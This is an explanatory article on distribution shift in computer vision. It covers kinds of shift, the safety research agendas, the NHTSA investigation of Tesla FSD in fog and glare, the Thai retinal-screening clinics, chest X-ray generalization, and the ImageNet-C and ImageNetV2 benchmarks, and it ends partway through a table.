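# Measuring how computer vision systems perform under distribution shift as they are deployed in more hazardous environments

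## What is distribution shift, and why did it become a research aim?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. It is very common in computer vision. For example, a company may train a driving system on footage of roads in one country and sell the car in another, or a hospital may replace its scanner but keep the software that analyzes the scans. Accuracy usually falls, often without any sign in the model's output. Researchers study how much accuracy falls, which changes cause the drop, and whether better training can reduce it. This work has become more pressing as vision systems have moved from sorting photographs to steering vehicles and reading X-rays, where an error can injure someone.

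### What a test score is evidence of

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label y from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "stop sign". To build one, engineers collect images, have people label them, and split the collection at random into two parts. On the larger part, the training set, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower the average loss

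L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is large when the prediction and the label disagree. This procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. The engineers then run the finished model on the smaller part, the test set, and report the share of correct answers.

*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang et al., 2023) explains that a test score is a good estimate of a model's accuracy if the training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution. This distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of encountering image x together with label y. If a model classifies 90% of 10,000 test images correctly, the standard error of its estimated accuracy under P is 0.3 percentage points.

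The test score estimates accuracy on P. It also estimates accuracy in deployment if the deployment distribution, Q(x, y), equals P. Otherwise, the score alone does not guarantee any minimum accuracy in deployment, because Q may favour exactly those images that the model gets wrong. Testing on more images from P only makes the estimate of accuracy on P more precise, but accuracy on Q is what matters in deployment.

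### What can change between P and Q

The joint distribution of images x and labels y can be split in two ways. P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) multiplies the frequency of each image by the chance of each label given that image, while P(x, y) = P(x|y)P(y) multiplies the frequency of each label by the chance of each image given that label. Kinds of shift are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays the same. The definitions here follow *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012).

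**Covariate shift** means that P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). (Statisticians call inputs "covariates".) Suppose engineers train a pedestrian detector on daytime streets and the car then drives at night. What counts as a pedestrian stays the same, but dark, low-contrast frames have gone from rare to common. The online textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons.

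Covariate shift should not harm a model that has learned P(y|x) correctly for every possible input. Amos Storkey argues this in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), using the example of lung cancer. A ban on smoking in public changes how many people smoke but not the risk for a person with given smoking habits, so a correct model of that risk needs no revision. Real vision networks, however, learn P(y|x) only approximately, and mostly for images like those in their training data.

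One statistical remedy is to weight each training example by the ratio Q(x)/P(x), so that the training set resembles the deployment data. Suppose that 1% of the training frames show night, but half of the deployment frames will. Each night frame then gets a weight of 50 and each day frame about 0.5, so in a set of 10,000 frames, 100 carry half the total weight, and the model picks up any quirks they have. If the training set has no night frames, there is nothing to re-weight. More generally, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the variance of the weighted estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close together.

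**Label shift**, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, means that P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Medical diagnosis is the standard example because a disease causes the symptoms and looks the same wherever it occurs, while its frequency varies. If a shadow on a scan is nine times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, a patient with that shadow has a 90% chance of being sick in a development set where half the patients are sick, but only about an 8% chance in a screening clinic where 1% are. A model that has learned the 50% rate will raise far too many alarms in the clinic, even though it detects the shadow correctly. If the clinic knows its own disease rate, it can easily correct the predictions by replacing the old class frequencies with the new ones. Otherwise, it has to infer the new frequencies from the unlabelled scans.

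**Concept shift** means that P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x) while P(x) = Q(x), so the correct labels change even though the distribution of images does not. For example, a medical body might lower the size at which a lung nodule counts as suspicious, and some scans labeled "benign" would then be mislabeled. Re-weighting the training examples doesn't help because some of their labels are out of date.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest of these to handle. They mentioned shifts in which both factors change at once only for completeness, because such shifts are rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". But these shifts seem unlikely to be rare for vision systems used outdoors. A driving system that moves from Arizona to Norway encounters different light, different signs and a different mix of road users at the same time.

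An engineer also cannot always tell which kind of shift has occurred. Checking that P(y|x) has stayed fixed requires labels from Q, which are usually missing, so Amodei and colleagues call the covariate-shift assumption both very strong and untestable. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) similarly shows that, under its assumptions, the data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Causal knowledge can sometimes settle the matter, but in image classification the direction of cause is arguable, because the dog causes the photograph, which then causes an annotator to write "dog".

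### New conditions, new classes, attackers

Most work on distribution shift in vision concerns familiar classes under new conditions, such as a cyclist in heavy snow. The correct label is one the model can give, so accuracy is a fair measure of its performance.

An animal that appears nowhere in the training data poses a different problem, because none of the available labels is correct, yet a standard classifier returns one anyway. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that has never encountered pets, finds some in an office, and tries to wash them with soap. Accuracy cannot measure performance here. The relevant measures are how reliably the system detects unfamiliar inputs and how many false alarms it raises. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) places this problem under anomaly detection, which includes out-of-distribution detection and open-set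 detection. It reported that detectors for large-scale images at the time still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous.

Unlike snow or fog, an attacker can tailor the input to the model, for example by searching for a pixel pattern that makes it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Research on such attacks therefore begins with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. It typically measures accuracy on the worst input within those limits, whereas research on weather or geography averages over Q. Usage varies on whether this counts as distribution shift. Adhikarla and colleagues treat adversarial shift as one of three main types, alongside shifts between subgroups and shifts to unseen data. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, treats distributional shift and robustness to adversaries as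 separate problems. The wider usage is correct by the formal definition, since attacked images follow a different distribution from clean ones, but the narrower usage makes it clearer that someone is choosing the images.

Distribution shifts also differ in how researchers obtain the test images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test set uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Natural shifts include new photographs of the same kinds of object and neighbouring frames of a video. Synthetic shifts include added noise, blur, simulated fog, JPEG compression, changes of artistic style and adversarial perturbations. Synthetic shifts are precise and easy to produce, because the same code can add the same fog to any image. Nobody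 can specify exactly what has changed in a natural shift, which makes natural shifts awkward to study but also more like those in deployment.

Taori and colleagues count as natural even a set of unmodified web photographs that other researchers had selected because a particular network misclassified them, so "natural" does not imply random or mild. Whether images are a shift for a given model depends on what that model trained on, not on whether the images are natural or synthetic. Simulated fog is no longer new to a model once engineers add it to the training set. Cartoons of cats are a shift for a model trained on photographs, but hardly one for a model trained on images from all over the internet. The models that Taori and colleagues tested in 2020 included some trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The boundary of the training distribution was different for those models than for the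 rest, and nobody could say exactly where it lay.

### From survey statistics to AI safety

The statistical problem is older than modern computer vision. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or conditions in the sample differ from those in the population. He showed that weighting each observation by the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is best, given enough data, when the model is too simple to capture the true relationship, and that a correct model does best without weighting.

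A workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference brought the subject into machine learning. In the book that came out of it in 2009, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues objected that textbook methods assumed identical training and test distributions, and they called for methods that explicitly allowed for the difference. Storkey opens his chapter by asking whether a company that wrote recognition software for its own cameras should worry about selling it for other makes. He also describes how collecting data can itself produce a shift. Sensors may well fail more often in the conditions that would yield extreme readings, so a data set can include calm days but miss storms. This is a problem for anyone building a system for hazardous places, because the missing records are the ones they need.

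For some time afterwards, researchers used terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found at least six names for the same idea, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including one from an earlier paper by their co-author Nitesh Chawla.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, treated distribution shift as a safety problem rather than just a statistical nuisance. It listed five practical problems behind accidents with AI, including robustness to distributional change. Its main concern was errors that go unnoticed. A classifier may give a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that no doctor reviews the case, and a safety check that itself relies on a trained vision system, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, may fail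 without any sign. The paper argued that the growing autonomy of AI systems made this worse, because a system in direct control of an industrial process, unlike one whose recommendations a person can overrule, may do harm before anyone can correct it.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a model trained on one distribution to often perform well on another, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a human. They proposed training a speech recognition system on a standard data set and making its confidence match its error rate on noisy and accented speech, without losing accuracy on the original data. They also asked for models that could estimate their own performance on new distributions, or bounds on it, and suggested computer vision benchmarks as one place to try this. From software engineering they borrowed the idea of a contract, which states the conditions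 under which a component will work. The implicit contract of most machine learning covers only cases where the training and test distributions are identical, and Amodei and colleagues wanted weaker conditions that an engineer could check.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues set two aims for robustness research, enduring rare and extreme events ("black swans") and withstanding adversaries. Their main example of a rare event is an unusual stop sign. It may be tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs, and sometimes a driver should ignore it, as when it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. They wrote that internet data and petabytes of driving footage had not made models reliable in such scenes. They called for benchmarks with unusual and extreme shifts, including ones that are hard for people, and preferred "wild" shifts that cause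 large losses of accuracy to mild ones. They also asked researchers to look beyond imperceptible perturbations to attacks that a person can see and attacks that the defender has not foreseen. They thought training against worst cases might also help with unusual ones, and proposed this as a direction for research.

Rare events like the stop signs need not involve any shift, a difficulty the agenda does not address. The officer with the upside-down sign may belong to P and still be absent from the test set, because something that occurs in one frame out of 100,000 has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing among 10,000 test frames. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) makes a related argument, that black swans can arise in an unchanging environment because people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Collecting more data from the same roads will eventually fill a gap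 in coverage, but it will not help with a road that is different in kind.

The agendas leave three questions for vision research. The first is whether the drops in performance that researchers produce in the laboratory also occur in cars and clinics, and with what consequences. The second is how to measure robustness. Adhikarla and colleagues define it as consistency between training and test performance, but concede that by this definition a model that does equally badly on both is robust. The third is how robustness to natural change differs from robustness to an attacker, and whether a defence built for one helps against the other.

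## What happens when deployed vision systems meet unfamiliar conditions?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. On October 17, 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the causes of the poor visibility included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

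NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla that November, described these conditions as "relatively common traffic occurrences". The case is unusually useful for studying distribution shift because the agency has published many of its questions and some of its findings, so outsiders can compare several possible causes of failure.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

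Until 2021 Teslas also carried a forward-facing radar, which sends out radio waves and times their echoes. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and glare does not affect them. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it built what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system was meant to detect when the cameras no longer gave a usable view and to warn the driver early enough to take over. This works only if the software detects the problem and the driver notices the warning and acts on it.

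NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage of the investigation on March 18, 2026, states that in the crashes reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies had revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA had now counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to analyse six more recent incidents. The investigation had grown from about 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million.

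Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, to NHTSA seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the software's degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the figures of nine crashes and 3.2 million cars. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. A failure rate in fog also requires the distance that FSD has driven in fog, which is missing. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for total mileage by month, driving mode and car model, but not by weather, so even a full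 answer would not provide that distance.

### The argument for cameras alone

Most of Tesla's rivals combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. When Tesla switched to cameras alone, IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that the approach was controversial because a car with a single type of sensor has no redundancy.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. In an August 2025 post quoted by Teslarati, a Tesla news site, he called the problem "sensor contention". If the radar and the cameras disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on, and it may choose wrongly. He added that this was why the driverless taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, could not use highways. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways that November. Tesla also says that it has fixed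 the glare problem in the cameras themselves. On an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

The contention argument has some merit. A crude radar can report a bridge or a metal sign as an obstacle, and a car that brakes hard for a bridge endangers whoever is behind it. But the argument is weakest in fog, where cameras provide little evidence against a radar echo and the software could treat the disagreement as a sign that something is wrong and slow the car down. Musk seems to have accepted part of this in private. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages to the site's editor in which he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He objected that no such radar existed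 and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. The editor, a persistent critic of Tesla's approach, replied that high-definition radars were already available.

Waymo takes the opposite position. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard engineering, as saying that lidar and radar are important for safety "under all conditions". Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and neither statement is a measurement. A useful comparison would be to run the same driving software through the same fog with and without radar and count the vehicles it misses.

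Tesla may have made some comparison of this kind. In the first stage, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and requests the emails, test records and reports behind it. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but its contents are not public and the title alone is weak evidence for that.

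Tesla's answers may never be made public. Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of one earlier response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Its answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. The case is now in engineering analysis, which according to Electrek is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. As of December 2026, the investigation appears to be still open, with no finding of a defect and no recall.

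FSD has continued to spread in the meantime. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders on December 3 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers. At least twelve EU countries now allow it, and Tesla hopes for approval in China.

### How much of this is distribution shift?

Fog changes how a road looks, but a crash in fog can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

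Tesla's training footage may have contained too little fog, glare and dust. This would be distribution shift in the ordinary sense, and more footage of those conditions should help. Alternatively, the image may not have contained the necessary information. If low sun saturates the sensor, the pixels where a pedestrian should appear are white, and no amount of training will recover the pedestrian, so the car needs a better camera or a second kind of sensor. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility points towards the second possibility, because it covers only conditions that the car cannot clear. It excludes ordinary rain, which the wipers can handle, and darkness, which the headlights can.

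NHTSA has asked for evidence that would help tell the two apart. In its July letter, the agency requests the number of training, validation and test examples that show fog, glare or dust for two versions of the software that detects poor visibility. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. If the training set contained many foggy scenes and the detection distance still fell sharply in fog, lack of training data would be a poor explanation.

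The degradation detector can also fail because of where Tesla sets its threshold. If it reacts to the slightest haze, it will constantly interrupt drivers and slow the car unnecessarily, but if it reacts only to dense fog, it will miss dangerous cases. NHTSA wants to know what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. If they did, part of the problem is Tesla's choice about which errors to tolerate, which it would have to make even with perfect training data.

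In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking out of the side window can hear a chime but cannot see a yellow icon. The change is unrelated to the vision model and matters only when the detector works, but a driver who misses the alert could crash despite a correct detection. The letter includes a question about which studies or tests the change was based on.

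Drivers may also have misunderstood what the car could do. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk in its letter and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla writes that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA also objected, in separate correspondence, to a feature that in its view promoted FSD to drowsy drivers.

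Not every crash of a camera-only car is evidence about distribution shift. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the system was on or that flashing lights confused the cameras. The driver being asleep would explain why he didn't intervene, but why the car failed to stop remains unknown without its logs.

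In the nine crashes, common conditions degraded the cameras, and the software that should have recognised this often did not. Amodei and colleagues had worried about this kind of silent failure in 2016. The crashes do not show how much of the loss in performance came from the training data and how much from the sensor.

### Eye clinics in Thailand

A system that rejects bad images avoids silent errors on them, but somebody has to deal with the rejections. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) documents this problem in Thai clinics that screened patients for diabetic retinopathy. This disease damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness if doctors find it late. Nurses at the clinics photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply.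 Google had developed a model that graded such photographs about as accurately as a specialist and could in principle return a result within minutes.

The researchers visited 11 clinics between November 2018 and August 2019, observed the screening and interviewed the nurses. The software checked the quality of each photograph and did not grade the poor ones. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). Lighting was a major cause. The pupil must be wide for a retinal photograph, which requires a dark room, and only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken.

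Under the study's rules, a patient whose image failed the check had to see a specialist at another hospital. Some patients faced a long trip and a day without pay, and nurses were annoyed when an image was rejected even though the eye looked healthy to them. Slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. The team later changed the procedure so that a specialist would review rejected images before anyone had to travel.

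The dim, blurry photographs were a real shift from the images the model's developers had in mind. But Beede and colleagues did not measure whether the model made more mistakes on them, since the software rejected most of them. A larger study by Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, did measure accuracy, following 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system was right in 94.7% of cases, and the retina specialists who checked the images in 93.5%. So the Thai clinics are a poor example of a model that fails under shift, although people often cite them as one. The poor lighting mainly reduced the number of patients the model could serve. The outage and the referral rule were problems of infrastructure and workflow, which a more robust model would not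 have solved.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

The clearest medical evidence of shift comes from a study that did not involve deployment, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from one or two of these sources to detect pneumonia, then tested them on images from the same sources and from others.

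The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Part of the explanation is that about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% of those from NIH and Indiana. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861. Networks could learn such a rule easily, because they could tell the two sources apart with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The token is a spurious feature because it was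 correlated with the diagnosis in the pooled training data but had no connection with the disease.

Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by drawing training sets from Mount Sinai and NIH that differed only in how often pneumonia occurred at each source. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one source as at the other, the model's score rose on its own test images but not in Indiana. The model thus scored higher on the ordinary test by relying on the shortcut. This is stronger evidence than the Tesla file because the researchers changed only the pneumonia rates. However, nobody treated a patient on the basis of these predictions, so the study does not measure how much harm the errors would have done in a ward.

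Vision systems need not lose accuracy at new sites. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked Google's retinal system after several years of routine use at 45 sites in southern India. They compared its output with the judgement of US ophthalmologists on photographs from 4,537 patients. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of patients without severe disease. This is a good result, but the test was favourable. Although the patients were new, the images were of a familiar kind, because Google had developed the original model using photographs from Indian eye hospitals, including the one that ran these sites.

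### Why the stakes rise in hazardous places

A model can become much less safe without any change to the model or to its performance in any particular kind of weather. Suppose, for illustration, that a driving system fails in 1 of 10,000 scenes in clear air and in 1 of 100 scenes in fog. If a share p of all scenes is foggy, the overall failure rate is

r = (1 − p) × 0.0001 + p × 0.01.

In a place where fog makes up 1% of scenes, r is about 2 in 10,000. If the company then offers the same system on a coast where fog makes up 20% of scenes, r rises about tenfold, to 21 in 10,000, and fog's share of the failures rises from half to 96%. This is pure covariate shift, since only the mix of images has changed.

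The company could easily miss the system's weakness in fog during testing. A random sample of 10,000 scenes from the first place contains about 100 foggy ones, and at a failure rate of 1 in 100 there is a 37% chance that the system gets all of them right. That failure rate may also be too low for the coast, where fog could be denser than it is inland.

Some machines work almost entirely in conditions that are rare elsewhere. A delivery drone can wait for smoke to clear, but a drone that searches for survivors after a fire almost always flies in smoke, so its failure rate in clear air hardly matters.

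Failures in such places also tend to do more harm. A photo app that mislabels a dog in the mist annoys its owner, but a car that misses a stationary lorry may kill somebody. If a failure in fog does five times as much harm as one in clear air, the move to the coast multiplies the expected harm by about 17 rather than by 10. The figure of five is an assumption, but the true figure is unlikely to be below one, because other drivers in fog also have less chance to get out of the way.

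Fog impairs the driver's vision as well as the cameras, so the usual backup, a human taking over, is least reliable when the system needs it. At 100 km/h, an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking, and the car needs roughly another 55 metres to stop on a dry road. If visibility is 60 metres, a warning that comes when the obstacle appears is too late. The system has to warn the driver before the car enters the fog or slow down by itself.

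The Thai clinics had more time to deal with a failure than a driver does. If the software rejected a photograph, the patient lost a day, but a specialist could still examine the eye the following week. A driver whose system stops working in a fog bank has to take control while the car is moving.

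## Which benchmarks test vision models under shift, and how were they built?

Evidence from the field usually comes late and reflects several causes at once, as it did in the Tesla investigation. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled test images on which anyone can run a model, so researchers can compare hundreds of models under the same shift before any of them is used on a road or in a clinic. The meaning of the scores depends on how the builders produced the shift, because altering old photographs, taking new ones and searching the web for difficult ones change the test set in different ways.

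Most benchmarks for image classification start from ImageNet. Its builders collected photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and animal from Flickr and other sites, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each one showed. Researchers train on about 1.3 million of these images and usually report accuracy on a separate validation set of 50,000. Accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice matches the label. Researchers use two networks trained on ImageNet as standard points of comparison, AlexNet from 2012 and ResNet-50 from 2015.

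### Altered images: ImageNet-C

The cheapest way to get a shift is to run code over images that already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this with the ImageNet validation set. They chose 15 corruptions from four families:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
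- weather (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness)
- digital effects (changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Many of these corruptions imitate effects that have a physical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, for example, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions and the whole set has 3.75 million images. Each damaged version keeps the original photograph's label, which is safe as long as a person could still recognise the object.

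The rules allow researchers to train on almost any data, but discourage training on the test corruptions. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily perform well on another, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would be weak evidence that a model could handle unforeseen ones.

In the first results, from 2019, ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%. The main score for corrupted images is a model's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. ResNet-50 therefore made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but only about a quarter fewer on corrupted ones. It improved most on images with changed brightness and least on those with frosted-glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that ResNet-50 was more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy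 to corruption as AlexNet did.

ImageNet-P, a companion set to ImageNet-C, was built from short sequences in which a picture slides, tilts or brightens slightly from frame to frame. A model's score is how often its answer changes during a sequence. These sequences are closer to what a moving camera records than ImageNet-C's still images are, but most later work uses ImageNet-C.

ImageNet-C simulates weather poorly. Its fog is a random cloud pattern laid over a flat photograph, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so a score on it cannot answer NHTSA's question of how far away a system still detects an object. The code also adds snow to any photograph, including indoor scenes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that the set lacks occlusions, translations and rotations, which are common in practice.

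Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, but their benchmark gives all 15 equal weight. A harbour camera often has to work in fog and never through frosted glass, so two models with the same score could perform very differently there. Some of the corruptions are also no longer new to models, because web-scale training sets already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. LAION-C, a 2025 successor, uses stranger distortions for this reason.

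*Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (Gojić, Vincan and colleagues, 2023) uses "natural robustness" for everything that involves no attacker. That includes ImageNet-C, which is a synthetic shift under the definition of Taori and colleagues.

### Repeated collection: ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 tests models on 10,000 new photographs of the same kind as ImageNet's, rather than on altered copies. To build it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the collection of ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could. They took candidate images that users had uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. They showed these to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48 and asked them to pick the images that fit a class definition, such as that of "throne". At least ten workers judged each image,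 and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The researchers then drew ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the copy than on the original set, whereas a perfect copy would have kept each model's score within about a point. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the best model of the time, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed.

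Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)],

where S is the old test set, D the distribution behind it, and S′ and D′ their new counterparts. The last bracket is luck in drawing the new sample, and with 10,000 images it is too small to matter. The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set. This was a serious suspicion, because researchers had been tuning their models against the same 50,000 images for years. But recent models had benefited from the most tuning and should then have lost the most, and they actually lost slightly less than old ones. Every point gained on the old set brought about 1.1 points on the new one. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, although overfitting that cost every model the same amount would have escaped this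 test.

The choice of images mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, requiring higher selection frequencies.

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

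All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, but accuracy differs by 14 points depending on which set is used. That is about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet.

### How much of the drop came from selection?

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in these measurements, so the matched set looked, if anything, slightly easier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matched set was harder, because the matching relied on noisy measurements.

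They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile holds only two-headed coins and another only fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. These have the same record as the two-headed coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time. Similarly, a Flickr image that eight of ten workers select might get fewer votes from most other groups of ten. An ImageNet image with the same score has passed an earlier vote, so its high score is less likely to be luck.

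In a simple model of this process, the new set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered Flickr pool. The intended distribution has weight n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the values used for illustration, 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered pool. Adding workers reduces that share, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

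Engstrom and colleagues then showed the images to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder to confirm. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. By this estimate, most of the drop occurred because the new images were harder. The drop is still a real loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence that models fail on new images that are as easy as the old ones.

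Labeling could also explain the drop. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes, but ordinary scoring accepts only one answer. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) reviewed every top prediction that 72 models made on about 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and accepted any correct label. Under this scoring, all the models were still 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2.

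No human labeller's score differed by more than a point between the sets. The labellers were five of the researchers, who trained themselves on the 1,000 classes using a 400-page guide and advice from a dog-show judge. They then labelled 1,000 images from each set in shuffled order.

| Labeller or model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
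| FixRes (trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
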